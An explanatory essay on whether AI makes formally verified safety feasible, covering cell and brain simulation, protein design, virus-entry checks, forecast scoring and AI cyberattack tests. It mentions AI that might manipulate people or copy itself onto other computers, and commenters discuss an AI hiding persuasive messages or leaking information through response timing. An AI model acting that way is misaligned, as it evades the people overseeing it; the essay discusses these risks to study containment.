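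His example is a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which Google scientists and their collaborators published in 2024. It covers only a millionth of the brain, but contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections and takes up 1.4 million gigabytes. People had corrected a few hundred of the cells by hand. One of the scientists thought a map of the whole brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

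Hatfield-Dodds said in a short talk that a safety proof for DNA would take a thousand years of microbiology. The number was a figure of speech, but the gaps in knowledge were real. Biologists couldn't explain about 40% of our RNA, and had only recently discovered that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut. The proof would also require quantum chemistry.

### From 20 minutes to a whole cell cycle

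The Illinois group has since simulated the minimal cell's entire life cycle, in which it copies its DNA, grows and divides. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that the simulated cycle lasted 105 minutes, on average within two minutes of the real one. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulations also reproduced the lifetimes of the cell's RNA messages and its number of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. Chance affects the reactions, so each simulated cell turns out slightly different, as real cells do.

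This is a large advance on 20 minutes, but still very far from simulating a human body. The simulation averaged the movements of molecules instead of following every atom, and it took six days of computing. It ran about 80 times slower than the cell itself, so simulating a year of this one cell's life on the same hardware would take about 80 years.

The researchers also repeatedly refined the simulation by comparing it with experiments, and used images of real cells to constrain its growth. Its accuracy therefore comes partly from fitting it to a cell they had measured in detail. They have not proved a limit on how wrong it might be about a cell in new circumstances, such as an infection.

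Biologists don't know what all the parts of this cell do. According to JCVI, the institute that created the cell, 149 of the genes in an earlier version had unknown functions in 2016. The number had fallen to 94 when Quanta Magazine (2022) reported on the 20-minute simulation. John Glass of JCVI told the magazine that to understand the cell fully, scientists would need to model the forces on every atom.

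AI doesn't seem to have been important here. The university attributes the new simulation to years of experiments, large computers and many collaborators, and doesn't mention AI.

### Maps of a mouse and a fly

AI has played a much larger part in mapping brains. In 2025, American researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. They first recorded almost 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*. They then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 layers and photographed each with electron microscopes. A team at Princeton used AI to reconstruct the cells from these pictures, according to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*.

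In September 2026, researchers from Google and the Janelia Research Campus completed a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has 166,000 neurons, the most in any brain map so far, and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

One of the AI tools behind the fly map starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. Correcting its mistakes still takes a great deal of work. The collaboration had a fully automatic reconstruction of a female fly's brain in 2019, but people need years to check and label a map of this size. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a cheaper method, identifies this proofreading as the main cost of mapping a whole brain. It expects to cut the total cost at least a hundredfold but has not yet done so.

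The next big target is mapping a whole mouse brain. One of the researchers behind the 2025 map told CNN that this wasn't yet feasible but might be in three or four years. He said the human brain is about 1,500 times the size of a mouse's.

Even a perfect map of a fly's brain would leave out most of what a simulation needs. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that the map describes the shapes and connections of neurons, but not all their electrical properties or how their chemical signals change over time. Programmers have used a simulation based on the map to play the video game *DOOM*, but they had to decide which neurons would control which moves.

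This kind of mapping also destroys the brain, so it can't supply the initial conditions for a living patient. One person's map also wouldn't be enough for a proof about everyone. When researchers compared the male fly with a female, they found 262 cell types that only one sex has.

### Why isn't good protein design enough?

AI has made faster progress with proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design small proteins to attach to five targets in the body, some involved in cancer or immune disease. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised biology programs proposed the sequences and helped choose which candidates to make, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* and Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (about 11%) attached to their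 targets.

An 11% success rate is useful for someone looking for a drug, because they can discard the designs that fail. If the designs succeed or fail independently, a batch of 30 has about a 97% chance of containing at least one that binds.

A safety proof, by contrast, has to show that a protein will never do something harmful, and a single exception makes it false. An attacker can also search for exceptions, so a low average error rate offers little protection.

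Success rates also vary widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. In another of OpenAI's experiments, the AI wrote new sequences for proteins whose shapes were already known. Infobae reports that 75 of 88 bound to one target, but only 8 of 59 to another. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data instead of learning how proteins work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. If they are right, the models will be least reliable for proteins unlike any in nature, which are the ones where accuracy matters most in a safety check.

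Binding is also only the first step. A protein may attach to a cell and do nothing, or it may set off a reaction that makes someone ill a week later. To predict which, a model has to cover what the cell and the rest of the body do next.

### Can a virus get in?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a way to avoid simulating the body. Ammann agrees that predicting how many times a patient will cough would require an impossible amount of measurement and computing. But a virus can't infect anyone unless it gets into their cells. Ammann therefore proposes pairing each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect people.

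This is a sound over-approximation because it treats every virus that might get in as dangerous, including harmless ones. It doesn't require measurements of a particular patient, as long as the list of surface proteins covers everyone.

Each calculation concerns a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. Researchers can already build detailed models of that size. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of the minimal cell that is 200 nanometres across, about half the real cell's width, and contains 7,193 proteins. But placing the molecules is easier than predicting what they will do, and a proof would also need a limit on the prediction's error.

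If the limit is too loose, the check will block almost everything. Suppose a harmless virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 surface proteins, which makes 30,000 pairs. Suppose also that the model is cautious enough never to miss a real danger, but raises a false alarm for one pair in 10,000. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that the virus passes is

$$0.9999^{30000} \approx 0.05$$

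So the check would reject 95% of harmless viruses of this kind. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how precise the model would have to be.

Ammann accepts that even a perfect version would rule out some gene therapies, many of which rely on modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. A simpler test that only checked whether a protein binds to human cells would also flag many drugs. Ammann proposes developing an antibody against each flagged protein and refusing to make a protein only if no antibody can neutralise it. This would require hospitals that can produce the antibodies quickly and a system to monitor the outside world for the proteins. Ammann acknowledges that all this is too hard for current technology.

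The proposal also assumes that checking one pair at a time is enough. Herpes simplex uses several of its proteins together to enter a cell, so a sound check might have to consider combinations, and there are far more of those than pairs. The proposal doesn't cover toxins, viruses that attack crops, or the CRISPR case that Dickson mentions. A virus that passes the check could also mutate later.

### A list of permitted sequences

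Omohundro's approved list requires even less biology. Before the machine makes a sequence, it checks for a biosafety authority's cryptographic signature approving that exact sequence. If someone tampers with the machine, its sensors detect this and erase the secret keys it needs to work.

People would have to prove that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature. This is a claim about software and hardware, and AI is already good at proving the software part. Proofs about the tamper sensors are harder, because they have to cover every physical attack that a capable opponent might try.

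The proof wouldn't cover the authority's judgement, so the machine would still make a dangerous sequence if the authority approved it by mistake. The approach also depends on people replacing the machines already in use. Omohundro complained in 2024 that anyone could buy a machine for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it made.

The main burden would fall on researchers, who constantly need sequences that nobody has made before. For OpenAI's first experiment, the authority would have had to approve 322 new proteins, 287 of which turned out not to bind. It could save time by approving whole categories of low-risk sequences, but defining those categories would require some of the biology that the list was meant to avoid.

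Another option is a list of known pathogens that the machine must never make. This would hardly interfere with ordinary research, and people could prove that the machine never makes anything on the list. But it wouldn't stop anyone from making a new virus, which is what people most fear from powerful AI.

### What about people?

Dickson's hardest example is a chatbot that must never produce misinformation. The user might post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers can't know in advance whose minds they would have to model.

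Ammann largely concedes this. Natural language is so open-ended that writing a safety specification for a chatbot seems intractable, and the method is also a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do. It works better where individual differences average out. Suppose each household's electricity use at a given moment typically differs from the average by 50%. If 10,000 households behave independently, their total typically differs from its expected value by only 0.5%, because the relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of households. A grid operator can plan for variation that small, but must also allow for events that make many people act at once, such as switching on the kettle at half-time in a football match.

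Some machines can be proved safe without predicting what people will do. A factory press can stop whenever a hand breaks a light beam, and the proof can cover every movement a human body can make. The model is therefore sound whatever the worker wants. This approach doesn't help when the harm is a change in someone's mind, because if the model allows any reaction to a message, every message counts as dangerous.

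A commenter under Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another commenter, building on an idea in the reply, suggested limiting how much information the AI can send. People would give the AI only problems with a single correct solution, and accept an answer only with a proof that it is correct and unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which is one bit of information, so it could not hide a persuasive message in its wording.

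We would still have to know how many bits are safe. After 1,000 such answers, the AI could in principle have sent 1,000 bits of its own choosing, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. The second commenter admitted that nobody knows a safe limit, and that an AI might send extra information through how long it takes to answer. The method also excludes most of what people use chatbots for, since there is no single correct way to write a letter or give advice.

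### Which delays could more AI remove?

Some delays in biology come from a shortage of labour for tasks such as proofreading brain maps and writing simulation software. Better AI is already reducing the proofreading work. The Illinois simulation was slow until a graduate student realised that copying the chromosome was holding up everything else and gave that task its own processor. AI agents can do a lot of this sort of engineering, and thousands of them could do it at once.

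Other delays come from measurement. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that AI's big gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. AI has begun to help with that work too, and it can reduce the number of experiments by suggesting which to run. It could propose a function for each of the minimal cell's unexplained genes in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test the proposals. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers explained about nine of these genes a year. With more laboratories, they could study many genes at once.

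The long-term effects of a new virus may take years to appear, so more laboratories wouldn't help much in studying them. Nobody can ethically infect volunteers with a virus that might kill them, and animals and cells in a dish are only partial substitutes, because a virus may affect them differently. These limits support Dickson's view that AGI would not soon make a full model of the body possible. A superintelligence would lack the same data, which supports his caveat that major help may never come.

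AI could help with the approved list much sooner, because the list mostly needs labour, apart from the tests of its tamper sensors. Ammann's virus-entry check also needs measurement. AI could write and run the models, but biologists would have to establish which proteins appear on human cells and how they vary between people.

They could also try the check on the more than 200 viruses that already infect humans. If it failed to flag even one, it wouldn't be sound. Passing would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that it's sound, because someone trying to defeat the check would look for a virus unlike any of those 200.

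## How have the forecasts fared?

Most people who put dates on their forecasts about AI and formal verification expected progress on proof to come later than it did, in one case by 24 years, and expected verified software to spread sooner than it has. There are hardly any forecasts about physical machines to score. The clearest is a bet about a lock, and the optimist will probably lose it because nobody seems to have tried to build the lock.

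### Josef Urban's bets

In 2014 Josef Urban, who works on automated reasoning, announced three bets in a talk at the Institut Henri Poincaré and offered to stake up to €10,000 on them. He restates them in his slides for *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora* (Urban, 2022).

Two of the bets concern Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, and Flyspeck, a formal proof of a theorem about packing spheres. *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013), by Cezary Kaliszyk and Urban, reported a program that proved 40.6% of Mizar's main theorems without help. Urban bet that programs would prove 60% of the theorems in both libraries by 2024 and 80% by 2034, using the 2014 versions of the libraries and 2014 hardware.

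Urban's slides mark the 60% bet as done in 2021, three years early. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) calls it only "largely" completed for Mizar. With seven minutes per theorem, the new system proved 60.4% of the theorems that the researchers had used to tune it, but only 58.4% of those they had set aside for testing. It also ran partly on a GPU server, which the bet doesn't allow, although the paper argues that this made little difference. In place of Flyspeck, the paper cites a program that proved 66% of the library of HOL4, a related proof assistant. A strict judge might reject the win on any of these grounds. But Urban had the pace about right. His bet implied a gain of 2 percentage points a year, and the provers gained slightly more.

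The 80% bet is still open. With more time and many separate runs, Urban's group had proved 75% of Mizar's theorems automatically by July 2021. Today's language models could probably do better, but they can't run on 2014 hardware, so the bet may never be settled on its original terms.

The third bet was about autoformalisation. Urban predicted that within 25 years, by 2039, computers would correctly translate half of the main statements in master's-level mathematics textbooks into formal language. They would not have to prove the statements.

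By January 2026, AI was doing both. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) describes having a language model formalize James Munkres's *Topology*, a standard textbook. A short script repeated the same prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times, telling the model to follow a file of rules and keep going. In two weeks, for about $100 in subscription fees, the model wrote 130,000 lines, including a 10,000-line proof of a single theorem. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports that a second project covered all 806 results in the general topology part of the book in 24 working days, with every proof complete.

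This is only part of one textbook, and the bet covers a whole curriculum. The bet also requires correct translations, and Urban found that the models sometimes wrote placeholders or special cases instead of the general definition. Still, the prediction looks likely to come true more than ten years early, and Urban now calls the 25-year estimate conservative.

His forecast for Fermat's Last Theorem was further off. In 2022 he expected people to formalise the proof with computer help by 2050, and a fully automated proof, which he said was hard to define, by 2070. Anthropic's agents finished the formalisation in August 2026. The 2050 forecast was technically correct, but anyone who had planned around it would have been badly misled. The 2070 forecast is harder to score because the agents wrote the whole formal proof themselves but followed an argument that mathematicians had already published.

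### Other forecasts about proof

Kevin Buzzard's project aimed to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results from the 1980s by 2029. This target wasn't a forecast, but it shows what a leading expert thought was realistic in 2024. Anthropic's agents proved the whole theorem about three years before that date.

A forecast from the summer of 2024 did much better. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, and Steve Omohundro wrote that many researchers in the field thought AI would prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in "about two years". "PhD level" is vague, but the date was close to right on any reasonable reading. AxiomProver had solved an open problem in algebra by early 2026, and the Fermat run came two years after the forecast, almost to the month.

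Forecasts made only months ahead were also too cautious. In July 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 45% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of the year, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold standard that year. A 45% forecast is only mildly wrong when the event happens, but this market had thousands of traders and less than six months left to run.

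In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster reviews predictions made that January. One was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, the forecaster thought the prediction had clearly failed, but after a closer look decided the case was more ambiguous.

Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher, is also often mentioned as someone who predicted AI mathematics early. After AI helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a formula for moving points around can be reversed, Fortune (2026) recalled that he had warned of a coming "supermathematician" about five years earlier. Buzzard told the magazine that the result showed language models had the potential to become one eventually. The warning looks right in direction, but it can't be scored because Fortune's account gives no date or test for it.

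### Will the bugs disappear?

Goldhaber and Omohundro also described a "potential positive scenario" for software. In 2025, a group would further train Llama 4, an open model from Meta, to write verified software and hardware. People would give it their existing code and documents, and it would return fast, provably secure replacements. The world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear," and chipmakers would use the same model to produce provably correct chips.

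The forecast included no probability and dated only the model's training, so it was more of a hope than a prediction. It hasn't come true. The best results on verified software came a year or more later, from general-purpose models at large companies, and in the autumn of 2026 Claude was still finding hundreds of old bugs in widely used libraries.

The same document contains a more modest forecast, which was about right for ordinary small programs. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that a team might need a year, at the time, to build a system that uses AI to control an industrial process safely, but that in two years an AI tool "may be able to" write a formally verified version in an afternoon, given a specification. The best agent in the Vero test wrote formally verified versions of most of the small repositories from their specifications, each in well under an afternoon. That doesn't show that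 an AI could do the same for a factory controller, whose proof may need a model of the factory.

In another example, from June 2026, Lean reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean without human help. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files up to a stated size limit. A program that never made any file smaller could also satisfy that theorem, so the tests still matter. But zlib is a real library, and the scenario predicted that flawed code would be replaced with verified versions like this one. It was wrong about how quickly everyone else would follow.

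One commenter on the 2024 post foresaw this. They accepted that AI could do most of the technical work, but were fairly confident that the full plan would still take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because people would have to change how they program and replace a great deal of existing infrastructure, much of it physical. Omohundro answered that programmers wouldn't have to learn verification, only realise that it mattered and tell an AI to do it, but he suspected this wouldn't happen on a large scale until AI had caused some disasters. Two years later, the commenter's estimate looks much more accurate than the scenario.

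Kleppmann was more careful in December 2025. He predicted that verification would probably go mainstream "in the foreseeable future", and said it wasn't hard to imagine AI fully automating the writing of proofs "in the next few years". Proof automation is progressing well, at least for small programs. The prediction about verification going mainstream will be hard to prove wrong, because it has no deadline and doesn't define "mainstream". He also expected culture to soon hold verification back more than technology would, which fits what has happened since.

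The Manifold market *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* is an attempt to make his prediction testable. It resolves to yes if a language made mainly for verification, such as Lean or Dafny, enters the top ten of the TIOBE index of programming languages before 2031. In May 2026 the market probability was 17%, but only about ten people had traded.

The test is also a poor one because, if Kleppmann is right, verification could become common while very few people learn Lean. He imagines programmers ignoring the code and proofs AI writes, much as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. A better test would be the share of new software released with a machine-checked proof of some useful property.

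### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro listed 14 projects that would advance provable safety. The eighth was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Burglars can open many front doors by inserting a "bump key", a key with all its cuts filed down, and tapping it with a mallet. Omohundro suggested a design that physically separates the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that someone working through the keyhole can't learn anything about the right key.

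Hatfield-Dodds had described four levels in verification, with a difficult gap between each and the next: the property people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. A lock involves all of these gaps and is small enough for one team to build. Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach, and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that the projects should happen but that he wasn't predicting they would. Goldhaber accepted, putting up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

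They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the proof covers mechanical picking, and someone has made at least three consistent copies.
- If the bet survives that date, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
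- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are all secure, and the people trying to pick it may study the design beforehand.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong forum, where they made the bet, settles disputes, with the forum's team as a fallback.

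Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies, since even one working lock would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock you can make only once isn't practical, and that someone might bend a part a few hours into a public contest. Another reader asked what counts as picking. A robot arm that takes the key out of its owner's pocket presumably doesn't, but a strange new tool might. Someone else answered that defining picking is a large part of what makes the proof difficult, so the bettors shouldn't try to finish the definition before making the bet.

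Leaving aside the charity clause, we can calculate how likely Goldhaber had to think the lock was for the bet to be worth taking. If $p$ is the chance that he wins, he breaks even when

$$10{,}000\,p = 1{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

In a later comment, Goldhaber said his own estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within the previous six months, and none had. He was unsure how much progress improvements in AI alone might bring, so he didn't concede.

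Nobody had registered an attempt in the discussion by July 2026, and no verified design has come to light since. Unless one appears with three finished locks before the end of December, Hatfield-Dodds wins. That would be fair, since the bet explicitly covered the possibility that nobody would try. But it would be weak evidence about AI, because we still wouldn't know whether a good team with current models could have designed the lock. The cancellation of the second call for physical applications in ARIA's programme is also weak evidence, because it came before anyone had failed.

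### The scores

| Forecast | Due | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 2014: programs prove 60% of two libraries | 2024 | About 60% of Mizar by 2021, on newer hardware | Slightly too slow |
| Urban, 2014: the same, 80% | 2034 | 75% of Mizar by 2021, with longer runs | Open |
| Urban, 2014: half of textbook statements translated | 2039 | AI formalised the general topology part of one textbook | Open, well ahead |
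| Urban, 2022: Fermat formalised with human help | 2050 | Done in August 2026 | Much too slow |
| Buzzard, 2024: Fermat reduced to results of the 1980s | 2029 | AI proved the whole theorem | Too slow |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024: PhD-level theorem proving | 2026 | Done | About right |
| Manifold, July 2025: 45% chance of olympiad gold | End of 2025 | Done | Slightly too slow |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026: no AI paper in a top mathematics journal | End of 2026 | In doubt by the summer | Probably too slow |
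| Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024: verified program in an afternoon | 2026 | Done for many small programs | Partly right |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024: software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear | From 2025 | No sign of it | Much too fast |
| Kleppmann, 2025: verification goes mainstream | None | Not yet | Can't be scored |
| Goldhaber, 2024: unpickable lock | 2026 and 2027 | No known attempt | Probably too fast |
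| ARIA, 2024: guaranteed safe AI in one narrow field | 2027 | Main effort moved to cybersecurity | Open |

### Why were people slow about proofs and fast about the rest?

Part of the explanation could be that different people made the forecasts. Urban called some of his estimates conservative, while the people who wrote about secure infrastructure wanted it to happen. But general optimism can't explain why Goldhaber and Omohundro, who made both kinds of forecast in the same document, were about right on proof but expected adoption far too early.

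In a January 2026 paper, Urban wrote that formalisation may become "quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026". He was right about ease. The Next Web reports that three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions took only three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. But "ubiquitous" was premature. Even in mathematics, which needs no physical equipment, people are slower to use the proofs than AI is to write them. None of Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat can currently enter Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and about 3,000 proposed changes were already open.

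Automated proof most likely advanced so quickly because the checker gives automatic feedback. Urban's early forecasts were accurate while provers improved in small steps. His errors became large once language models could use that feedback for days at a time, a change he had no trend to extrapolate from in 2014.

Funding went to the work that gave good feedback. Scientific American describes an AI industry "fixated on pure mathematics", partly because proofs are a better way to compare models than judging which writes the more convincing poem. A start-up that proves a famous theorem gets headlines and perhaps investors. Nobody is racing in the same way to build a verified lock, and Goldhaber lowered his estimate because no project had started. Funding for verified software may now be catching up. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes energy and capital moving towards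 rewriting the world's important software to be secure by design.

Measurement probably matters too, but the forecasts are poor evidence for it. Someone who builds a lock has to make parts, test them and persuade experts to attack the result. Each round takes weeks, while a proof checker takes seconds, which is a good reason to expect slower progress. But the table has only two forecasts about physical design, and neither design reached the stage where measurement would have caused the delay.

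### What do people expect now?

The best-supported current forecasts are again about mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 still wouldn't be able to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a machine can check. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave an 83% chance that his prediction would fail, which their market defines as an AI being able to do this for at least three quarters of the proofs that mathematicians post to the preprint server arXiv in 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 127 people had given an 85% chance by December 2024 on a similar question, *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*.

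Both figures predate the Fermat run and now look low. The main obstacle may be that some published proofs are wrong, as Axiom found with the classification of finite simple groups, and no AI can faithfully convert a wrong argument into a valid proof. The market's threshold of three quarters allows for some such errors.

Forecasters also expect AI to help with proofs before general AI arrives, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that help had to wait for general AI. In July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. Metaculus uses its own definition, so this date doesn't correspond exactly to AI at expert level on any task.

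In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton forecasts the order in which the two will arrive. To count as superhuman, an AI must take a problem that a mathematician could have solved informally in about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. The AI systems of 2026 needed days for their most famous results, and mathematicians helped with some of them, so nobody has shown that these systems meet the standard in general. But they are much closer to meeting it than to automating most jobs.

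Quinn Dougherty's *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (October 2025) is more useful for software and machines because Dougherty says where he expects verification to fail. He bets that AI will become far better than people at finding proofs before it can cause a catastrophe. He is confident about simple functions that take an input and return an output. He thinks specifications for human values, or even for mechanical engineering, would have gaps that a powerful AI could exploit. He calls proving things about neural networks themselves a "nonstarter".

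He was more pessimistic about programs with side effects, such as those that write to memory or send messages. In a footnote he called extending formal methods to these "far future space age scifi tech" and said people hadn't made much progress on it. A year later, Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's encryption included a model of memory and Linux processes. This suggests that he too underestimated how quickly software verification would progress, though it doesn't refute him, because encryption is closer to a simple function than most software is. Nothing has yet contradicted his doubts about mechanical engineering.

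Almost nobody has published a dated forecast about AI modelling real machines. A useful forecast would name the machine, the date and the measurement. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2028 an AI will take a pump's manual and a week of test data and produce limits on the pump's behaviour that hold in the next 3,000 trials. We could learn something about AI whether that prediction succeeded or failed.

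## Does the help arrive before the dangers it is meant to meet?

AI began to help verify software before anyone had built a superintelligence, but after AI had become good at breaking into computers. In biology, AI is much further from making proofs possible, so the dangers may arrive even longer before the help does.

### Two deadlines

Dickson expects AI help with verification to arrive with superintelligence, after the threats it is meant to meet. Even if the help arrives before superintelligence, it could still come too late. Suppose vandals can use AI to hack the water tank's controller from 2026, an engineer can use AI to verify it from 2027, and superintelligence arrives in 2035. The help would then come eight years before superintelligence but a year after the danger.

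Late help can still be useful. If the engineer verifies the controller in 2027, it can resist every later attack of the kind the proof covers, so the delay might lead to only one flooded basement. Late help would be less useful against a virus that spreads around the world, because the first failure could do most of the damage.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the framework as meant for AI that can give a rogue actor significant help in causing large-scale harm but can't discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. AI in this range might manipulate the people it talks to, copy itself onto other computers, or improve itself without human help. Ammann wants to use proofs to contain such an AI while people get useful work out of it.

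Ammann also wants to use proofs to protect software, power grids and water supplies from attack. A developer needs a containment system only before running a dangerous AI itself. These defences are needed sooner, because attacks could start as soon as anyone else runs one.

### Breaking into a hardened network

Software security is the best test case because we can observe both the attackers and the defenders. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model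 released in 2026 would beat it.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's easier test network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

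The test was easier than an attack on a real company would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. People can remove them from models with downloadable weights, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks such models with similar abilities may appear in 2027.

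There is less evidence of a surge in real attacks. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026. Another tracker had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but many of the people using AI to find flaws are defenders. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one update of its Chrome browser, according to *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026).

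VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has stayed steady. If the share holds, twice as many recorded flaws would mean about twice as many exploited ones. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a narrower list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers used. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that CISA added 245 flaws to this list in 2025 and 283 so far in 2026, an increase of about a sixth. The two counts suggest increases of different sizes, and evidence of attacks often surfaces months later.

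Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner, which leaves defenders less time to install fixes. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to the French news report *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Clubic, 2026).

### Finding flaws, fixing them and ruling them out

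Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and publishes a running count of what happens to them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
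| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the unfixed ones may not be real, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without the outside check. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, just 15 more than in early September, while Claude found almost 12,000 new candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products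 with Anthropic's models.

Large companies are coping better than volunteer maintainers. NDTV reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for desktop Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

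Finding and fixing flaws one by one also favours the attacker, as Galois argues, because an attacker needs only one good flaw and the defenders have to find them all. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the defenders' AI has an independent 95% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds every one is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1%. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including those nobody has found. Ammann makes a related argument, which is that an AI that finds bugs is just as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas verified software could let defenders leave the contest altogether.

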